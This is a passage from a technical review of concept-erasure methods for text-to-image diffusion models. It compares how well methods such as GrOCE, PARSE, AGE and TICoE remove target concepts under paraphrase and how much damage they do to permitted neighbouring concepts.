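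Training on varied prompts helps with new contexts more than with new words, because almost all the prompts still contain the keyword. For nudity, the prompts combine the word "nudity" with nouns such as "man", "portrait" and "torso", and none of the published examples uses "naked" or "undressed". One test left out the name and described the video game character Mario by his appearance. With UCE, resemblance (lower is better) was 9.6 for the plain name and 77.3 for the description. Varied training raised resemblance for the description with UCE (from 77.3 to 84.6), ESD (from 48.5 to 59.1) and ACE (from 1.4 to 5.3), and lowered it with AP (from 38.1 to 33.8) and AGE (from 15.4 to 9.4). These results cover only one description, so they aren't conclusive, but they give no sign that varied contexts generally solve the problem of synonyms.

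In the nudity test on the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found fell from 377 to 212 for ESD and from 355 to 172 for AP, compared with 743 without erasure. It rose from 39 to 49 for ACE, which was already the strongest method. The comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the layers, because Pham and colleagues also changed which layers they trained for this test. They chose cross-attention, while earlier work had mostly trained the other layers.

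Another result casts doubt on the explanation for UCE. When the team mixed the celebrities' names with random numbers instead of related terms, erasure was equally good (2.9), and retention rose to 37.0, better than with the related terms or the keyword alone. At least in this case, the benefit doesn't depend on covering more of the concept's meaning.

In a test of the method with one actor, five prompts worked nearly as well as 50. Prompts that included one or two companions or objects gave the best balance. Long prompts weakened the erasure, probably because the person made up too little of the scene.

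### Finding the related words automatically

Other methods keep the developer's single phrase but use a program to search for related phrases. Their aim is similar to that of the prototypes Cai and colleagues use for broad concepts with several clusters, but these programs start from words rather than pictures.

*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) arranges the text encoder's vocabulary as a graph, linking two words if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3 and rises slightly where similarities vary more. To erase "bear", the program spreads a score outwards from that word to all words within two links of it, so that words with many strong connections to "bear" score highly. The eight highest-scoring words join "bear" in a cluster. The program then deletes every word in the user's prompt that is too close to the cluster and passes the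 shortened prompt to the generator.

Preparing to erase ten concepts took 1.73 seconds, compared with 389 seconds for MACE. Erasing Snoopy lowered the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the character from 28.6 to 16.9, while pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu had an FID of exactly 0 relative to the originals. The FID is 0 because the generator receives the same text and draws the same picture when the program deletes nothing from a prompt. The score is therefore little evidence of how the method handles prompts that contain a permitted word near the target.

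The main difficulty is choosing the cluster. When Han and colleagues skipped that step, the FID for other characters rose from 0 to 427. Larger clusters also slightly harmed permitted content. In the paper's illustration, the cluster for "bear" contains "grizzly" and "panda". EraseBench lists the grizzly as a paraphrase of "bear" but the panda as a similar animal to keep, although zoologists classify giant pandas as bears. You can't tell from the similarity between words which of these the developer meant.

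When the prohibited phrase is "monster", the method also suppresses mummies and zombies, and when it is "violence", the method changes a prompt about two men fighting. Han and colleagues do not report how often the method catches paraphrases in general. Because it works only on the prompt, it can't stop content that the prompt never suggests.

### Subtracting in proportion

Semantic Surgery, the method of Xiong and colleagues, edits the embedding of the whole prompt and doesn't delete words. It first estimates how strongly the concept is present, then subtracts a matching amount:

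e′ = e − ρ · (c − e₀)

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − β) / γ))

Here e, c and e₀ are the embeddings of the prompt, the target phrase and the empty text. The number a is the cosine similarity between e and the direction c − e₀, β is a threshold, and γ sets how sharply the estimate ρ rises from 0 to 1 around β.

The calculation uses embedding similarity, so a close synonym can trigger the subtraction even if the prompt doesn't contain the target phrase. With hypothetical settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, a prompt with a similarity of 0.60 gets 88% of the full subtraction, while a more distant paraphrase at 0.45 gets 27%. Lowering β would increase the subtraction for that paraphrase, but also for permitted prompts with the same similarity.

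Subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove the features birds share twice, which could damage depictions of other birds. Xiong and colleagues therefore join the detected concepts into one comma-separated text and subtract its embedding once. For critical uses, a detector can also check the finished picture and trigger a second attempt with a stronger subtraction, which requires another round of generation.

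### Expanding the erased subspace

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) replaces the single direction with a subspace, a set of several directions that the edit removes together. Its method, PARSE, selects related words by their effect on the picture. It measures how each word in the vocabulary changes the network's noise predictions, then ranks the words by how closely this change matches the target's. PARSE then uses CLIP to check sample pictures for the highest-ranked words and keeps only the words whose pictures consistently show the target. When the target is "apple", this step drops "fruit", because many pictures of fruit contain no apples.

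The remaining vocabulary becomes the list of concepts to preserve. The program first subtracts from the target's directions any part they share with preserved concepts, then removes what is left from the cross-attention values. Suppose a preserved concept points along (1, 0, 0) and the target along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Only the second entry belongs to the target alone, so the edit sets that entry to zero. The preserved concept does not change, and the target shrinks to (0.6, 0, 0).

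A paraphrase at (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) would become (0.5, 0, 0.7) and might still produce the target through its third entry. PARSE therefore searches the edited model for embeddings that still produce the target. If the part of such an embedding outside both the erased and the preserved directions is large enough (above 0.6 for a vector of length 1), PARSE adds that part to the erased subspace. In this example, that part has a length of about 0.7, so PARSE erases the third entry too. It repeats the search up to five times.

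The rule against changing preserved concepts can't be fully strict, because the preservation list averages about 40,000 words and the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have only 768 entries. The vectors for that many words would normally span the whole space and leave nothing to remove, so the program presumably protects only their main directions.

The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector found the target, for prompts containing the phrase itself and for EraseBench-style paraphrases. AdaVD, an earlier method, removes only the target's own direction.

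| Method | Nudity, phrase | Nudity, paraphrases | Parachute, phrase | Parachute, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.2% | 80.1% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| AdaVD | 2.1% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| UCE | 23.4% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| ESD | 4.2% | 39.7% | 3.2% | 31.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.2% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| Semantic Surgery | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| PARSE | 2.1% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

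AdaVD and PARSE performed the same on the exact phrases, but AdaVD let through ten times as much nudity when the wording changed. The images were checked with NudeNet and an ordinary image classifier, so the pattern in EraseBench doesn't depend on scoring with CLIP. Semantic Surgery came within half a point of PARSE without changing any weights.

It is uncertain whether the parachute columns report results for parachutes, because another table in the same paper lists identical figures for eight earlier methods under "garbage truck". EraseBench's lists of objects also don't include parachutes, and the paper doesn't explain where the paraphrases of "parachute" came from.

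PARSE takes more computing time to set up than the other methods. Recording the effects of the whole vocabulary took 4.9 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, but a developer only has to do this once per generator. Each target then takes about 11 minutes. Erasing nudity hardly affected ordinary pictures, with an FID of 14.2 both before and after.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that searching through single vocabulary items works less well for concepts that need several words or depend on context. The filtering step also relies on CLIP to check whether a sample picture shows the target, which is much easier for "apple" than for "harmful".

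## Over-broad suppression: permitted content near the phrase

Suppressing a target phrase can also affect permitted content near it in three ways. One is that the filter can withhold a permitted picture entirely, as when Stable Diffusion's filter blocked a picture of dolphins. Researchers measure this by counting the permitted pictures that a filter withholds.

The user may also get a picture that doesn't match the prompt. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on matching safe and unsafe captions and pictures. When SafeCLIP encoded a prompt for a chef slicing meat, the knife and the meat disappeared from the picture. Another prompt, involving the colour red, produced a dog instead of a boy. Such pictures can look flawless, so a person or a classifier has to check whether they match the prompt.

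A third possibility is that the requested thing appears but looks worse or varies less. FID tests on everyday captions would mostly miss this.

### Near in the space but not in the policy

Two things tend to be close in CLIP's space if they look alike, occur in the same scenes or share words in their captions. A policy separates things on other grounds, such as who could be hurt, who gave consent or what the law forbids. A camera and a gun are both small, dark objects that people hold up, aim and "shoot", but a weapons policy would cover only the gun.

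An edit based only on the phrase has no information about which nearby concepts the developer wants to keep. If "kitten" and "lynx" were equally similar to "cat", removing the direction of "cat" would weaken both equally, although the developer wants to remove kittens and keep lynxes. In EraseBench, the method that suppressed kittens best also did the most damage to lynxes and tigers. To separate them, the developer has to supply more than the phrase, such as a list of concepts to preserve, a well-chosen replacement concept or example pictures.

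### How far the damage spreads

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing one concept affects others. Their test set, NetFive, has 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a central concept, such as the English springer, and four others that an image classifier often confused with it. The team generated 500 pictures per concept and counted how often the right label was among the classifier's first five guesses. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is the fall in that share:

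Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G₀ is the share for the original generator and Gₑ the share after the erasure.

With the empty text as the replacement concept, erasing a concept mostly damaged related ones. Erasing the English springer reduced its own share to 0 and strongly reduced the shares of the other four breeds, while most concepts in the other groups hardly changed. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

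Images of two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells), got worse whatever the team erased, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The unedited generator already drew these two less reliably than the rest, getting them right roughly 60% to 80% of the time. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector. Content that a generator already draws unreliably may therefore be at risk even when it is far from the target phrase, and a test on popular subjects would miss this.

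Erasing "gun" or "nudity" also did little harm to the other 23 concepts. But NetFive contains no toy guns, swimmers or statues, so it doesn't test the effect on permitted content close to those two targets.

The damage spreads further when a developer erases several concepts at once. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues took ten easily recognised classes, including churches, golf balls, parachutes and French horns, and erased five at a time while trying to keep the other five. Although the classes have little in common, ESD reduced recognition of the kept ones from 97.6% to 56.1%, and UCE reduced it to 49.5%.

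### Choosing what takes the concept's place

The team also compared seven replacements for each group's central concept: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty text.

The synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was also the worst at erasing the target, because the generator went on drawing much the same thing. The unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty text. The general category seems a natural choice, but replacing "English springer" with "dog" still harmed the other breeds. It also erased slightly less well, with figures of 83% for garbage trucks and 78% for cassette players. (The appendix labels these as recognition scores, which would mean that the erasure had mostly failed. It calls the shortfall small, so they are probably the size of the fall.)

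Replacing a concept with a close relative preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. Replacing "garbage truck" with "moving van", for instance, presumably changes the network less than replacing it with nothing. Prohibited content is harder to replace this way, because its close relatives may be prohibited too. A developer has to find one that the policy permits, and it isn't clear what that would be for a word like "harmful".

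Bui and colleagues automated the search in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure, or AGE. For a target phrase c, the program considers the 100 closest entries in a vocabulary, and mixtures of them. It looks for the replacement r that makes the following sum large, while adjusting the network's weights to make the sum small:

‖ε(c) − ε₀(r)‖² + λ · ‖ε(r) − ε₀(r)‖²

Here ε is the noise prediction of the edited network and ε₀ that of the original. The first term is small when r is a synonym of c, so the search avoids synonyms. The second is large when the edit has disturbed r, usually because r is a near neighbour of c. The program therefore keeps repairing the neighbour that is disturbed most. For "nudity", the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

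The table shows how often the classifier recognised the ten classes, again counting its first five guesses. For the synonym columns, the team kept only alternatives, such as "trash truck", that reliably produced the right object in the unedited generator. Concept Ablation (CA) is an earlier erasure method.

| Method | Erased classes, by name | Erased classes, by synonym | Kept classes, by name | Kept classes, by synonym |
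|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.6% | 92.5% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| ESD | 11.1% | 18.4% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.8% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| CA | 3.2% | 32.6% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| MACE | 2.4% | 15.3% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| AGE | 4.3% | 37.7% | 95.6% | 90.0% |

AGE preserved the kept classes almost completely, but a synonym brought back an erased class nearly nine times as often as its name did. With UCE, synonyms rarely brought back erased classes, but the method lost half of what it should have kept. AGE seems to retain more partly because its erasure is more sensitive to paraphrase. However, the synonym list includes loose matches, such as "cathedral" for the church and "Welsh springer spaniel" for the English springer, so some of the surviving pictures show things that a developer might want to keep.

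The vocabulary that AGE searches for replacements also matters. In one experiment with a list of lookalikes written by ChatGPT, AGE kept 96.5% of the permitted classes recognisable, but the erased classes were still recognisable in 58.2% of pictures. For "church", the search chose replacements such as "chapel" and "shrine". With ImageNet class names as the vocabulary, 94.4% of the permitted classes stayed recognisable, and the erased classes were recognisable in 6.5% of pictures.

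In a larger test, the team tried to erase all 25 NetFive concepts at once and checked 75 others. ESD left 21.7% of the target concepts and 72.1% of the others recognisable. AGE with a vocabulary of common English words had similar results, at 19.8% and 73.9%. With ImageNet's class names as its vocabulary, AGE kept 91.8% of the other concepts recognisable, but also 34.4% of the targets. UCE erased nearly everything, leaving 0.1% of the other concepts recognisable.

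### Harmless phrases near the safety categories

Vice and colleagues measured damage around the seven I2P categories instead of everyday objects. They asked ChatGPT-4o for ten harmless word associations per category. Most of the phrases, listed in their supplement, are idioms, such as "slashing prices" for violence, "stealing the spotlight" for illegal activity, and "jaw-dropping view" for shocking content.

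They removed the categories from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE and Receler and generated 100 pictures per phrase. They then measured how much closer the edit had moved these pictures to ones generated without any prompt:

shift = similarity to unprompted pictures after the edit − similarity before it

The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but in their text a positive number means a move towards the unprompted pictures. For SafeCLIP, which changes the text encoder, they compared text embeddings instead, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for the other two. The table gives the shifts, apparently in hundredths.

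| Method | Removed categories, average | Harmless phrases, average | Harmless phrases near violence | Harmless phrases near harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 18.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 19.6 |
| Receler | 12.8 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 20.9 |
| SafeCLIP | 16.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

With Receler and SafeCLIP, the harmless phrases moved slightly further than the categories the edit was meant to remove. The paper's introduction reports shifts of up to 32% for harmless concepts, but the largest in the results table is 22.5. In a separate analysis, Vice and colleagues found that the UCE pictures had become more alike in every category.

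These figures are weak evidence that closeness caused the damage. The experiment had no unrelated phrases for comparison, so the edits may have shifted everything by a similar amount. The idioms are also an odd test, because few people ask for a picture of "slashing prices". If the original generator drew blades for that phrase, moving away from them would be an improvement. One of the phrases for violence, "smash and grab", describes a kind of robbery.

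Vice and colleagues assign a disruption of zero to every method that does not change the model's weights, including Safe Latent Diffusion and their own method. Theirs blends the user's prompt with a safe alternative when a detector flags the prompt, so its disruption is zero only if the detector never flags a harmless prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion can also change pictures for harmless prompts. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) used it at its maximum setting to suppress single concepts such as "cat", and the generator kept only 58.8% of its ability to draw related concepts.

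### The argument that neighbours must suffer

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this kind of damage if it removes a concept thoroughly. Their argument has three premises:

1. The evidence for a concept is spread over the words that usually occur with it, not just its name.
2. Removing only the response to the name therefore leaves the concept recoverable.
3. Related concepts share many of those accompanying words, so removing the response to them as well damages the related concepts.

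The study tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. Some prompts named the target, some described its usual surroundings without naming it, and others named related or unrelated concepts. CLIP assigned each picture the best-matching label from a list of 65. The table shows six of the methods, and its last two columns are relative to the unedited generator. SEOT alters the prompt's embedding during generation.

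| Method | Target recognised when named | Target recognised when not named | Related concepts preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEOT | 17.4% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| RECE | 0.6% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.4% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
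| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

In the first row, the unedited generator drew the target in 58.7% of pictures whose prompts did not name it, which supports the claim that accompanying words carry much of the evidence. However, the share varied widely between targets.

Evidence is mixed on whether a name-only edit leaves the concept recoverable. UCE received only the target's name, yet it cut unnamed appearances from 58.7% to 10.5%. The standard deviation across the five targets was 23.4 points, which is consistent with one target still appearing in about half of the pictures and the other four never appearing. Editing the response to a name can therefore remove much more than the name, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

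All 13 methods harmed related concepts more than unrelated ones on average, as the third premise predicts. The generator's internal activations show the same pattern. When a retraining method called TRUST erased "horse", the activations moved by 15.8 units for horse prompts, 8.8 for ponies, donkeys and deer, and 3.1 for castles and cars.

But the amount of damage depends heavily on the method. RECE and STEREO removed the target about equally thoroughly, but RECE preserved three times as much of the related concepts, so most of STEREO's damage was unnecessary. TRUST, which is designed to change only the neurons most associated with the target, suppressed 94.2% of named targets and preserved 76.4% of related concepts. No method achieved both 90% suppression and 80% preservation.

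### What the proof establishes

Wang and colleagues also give a proof. They represent each prompt by the average output of one cross-attention layer halfway through generation, and each concept by the region its prompts occupy. The overlap κ is the share of the target concept's region that other concepts also occupy.

Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited generator still shows the target. Let L be the most that this probability can change when the activation moves by one unit. A prompt that used to show the target with certainty must now show it with probability ε at most, so its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε) / L. Prompts for other concepts that lie in the shared part of the region have to move as well. If γ is the average movement for other concepts, this gives

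γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

Variations in ordinary prompts give an estimate of about 0.174 for L. With this value and ε = 0.05, the activations for the target must move by about 5.5 units. Activations for other concepts must move too, by at least 4.4 units for "horse" (κ = 0.81) and 1.5 units for "castle" (κ = 0.27).

The last step of the proof also assumes, in the appendix, that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the overlap. But κ is a share of the target's region, not of the other concepts' prompts. For "horse", 81% of all other prompts, including those for castles and violins, would have to lie in the horse region. Such a high share is plausible at best for closely related concepts.

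The bound also concerns activations rather than pictures. An edit could change the activation for a donkey prompt without making the donkey any less recognisable. So even if every assumption holds, the proof does not rule out an edit that stops the model from drawing horses but leaves it able to draw good donkeys.

Another weakness of the experiments is that many of the "related concepts" fall within the target concept. For example, the five neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A developer who erases "dog" presumably wants labradors to disappear too, so STEREO's preservation score of 1.8% for this group is arguably a success. Such neighbours also raise the overlap. Mares cover 78% of the horse region, compared with 41% for donkeys.

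The cat results are more convincing because four of the five neighbours are wild cats (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) and the fifth is the kitten. STEREO preserved 27.6% of the group on average, so even if it preserved no kittens, the average for the four wild cats was at most 34.5%.

The confusion also affects the claim that damage grows with overlap. STEREO preserved 32.0% of the neighbours for "castle", the target with the lowest overlap, then 27.6% for "cat", 14.7% for "horse", 13.8% for "bear" and 1.8% for "dog", the target with the highest. But ranking the four animals by how many of their neighbours belong to the target would give the same order. For five further targets, including "snake" and "car", average preservation over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

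The overlap estimate is also unstable for some concepts. For "castle" it is 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.27 halfway through generation, although the ranking of the targets changes little.

Wang and colleagues also found damage to neighbours in a newer generator, FLUX.1 Schnell. After ESD erased "dog", "cat" or "castle", the generator preserved 36% to 41% of the related concepts and at least 95% of the unrelated ones. Its T5 text encoder showed no measurable overlap between the targets and their neighbours, so replacing CLIP with an encoder that separates concepts better may not prevent the damage. The study did not test harmful content, but the problem could well be worse for "violence", whose usual contexts overlap with those of sport, news and medicine.

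### Adding pictures to the phrase

Pictures of the target can supply information that the phrase lacks, but using them can also suppress more permitted content. Co-Erasing, an earlier method, combined text with such pictures. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), methods like this can suppress unrelated things that share a shape or pose with the target. The paper's method, TICoE, is designed to avoid this while covering more wordings for the target.

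For the text, a language model writes many descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each training step, the program mixes their embeddings e₁ to eₙ at random:

e = Σ wᵢ eᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

The conditions on the weights keep the mixture between the descriptions. The program can also add a little random noise.

The unedited generator makes 200 pictures of the target. The program adds noise to a picture, encodes it at three sizes and combines the results, so the network receives both fine details and the general layout. It then trains the network towards the same goal as ESD. Li and colleagues expect this to separate features that belong to the target from those that merely accompany it.

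The retention test used concepts that resemble the target in shape or setting, with CLIP as the classifier. The first three columns show results after erasing "gun", and the last two after erasing "tench", a freshwater fish.

| Method | Camera | Phone | Umbrella | Whale | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| ESD | 68.3% | 79.6% | 92.6% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
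| UCE | 87.3% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 75.6% | 59.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7% | 53.1% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| TICoE | 92.1% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 96.3% |

TICoE stayed within about two points of the unedited generator on all five, and no guns appeared for ordinary gun prompts. Its lead over Co-Erasing is large, but its lead over UCE on cameras is less certain. Most of the camera percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 63, which suggests that 63 pictures were tested and that the lead over UCE was three pictures.

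Li and colleagues also gave the other methods the same set of descriptions. UCE then left guns in 2% of the pictures for gun prompts, down from 8%, but its retention fell from 87.3% to 39.7%. ESD's retention fell from 68.3% to 60.3%. Covering more wordings therefore made UCE and ESD lose more permitted content, as expected from the entanglement argument, while TICoE kept 92.1% with the same wordings. (These retention figures seem to be for cameras, since TICoE's matches its camera result exactly.)

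It is less clear that the pictures explain this advantage. For a version trained without the multi-scale picture component, the team reported gun erasure and general picture quality, but not retention. With the component, retention was 92.1% at the chosen weight of 0.5, but 71.4% at 0.25 and 79.4% at 1.0. With 100 example pictures instead of 200, it was 74.6%. A developer would probably have to tune these settings again for each new target.

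These results show that methods can ease the tradeoff considerably, but not that they can remove it. Cameras and umbrellas are fairly distant from guns, and the tests included no water pistols or film props. Wang and colleagues did not include TICoE among their 13 methods, so there is no result for it on closer pairs such as cats and lynxes. Pictures also help little when permitted and prohibited content look the same. One of the prompts Li and colleagues used to check that guns had disappeared was for a revolver displayed in a museum, which a policy written by Piao and colleagues permits.
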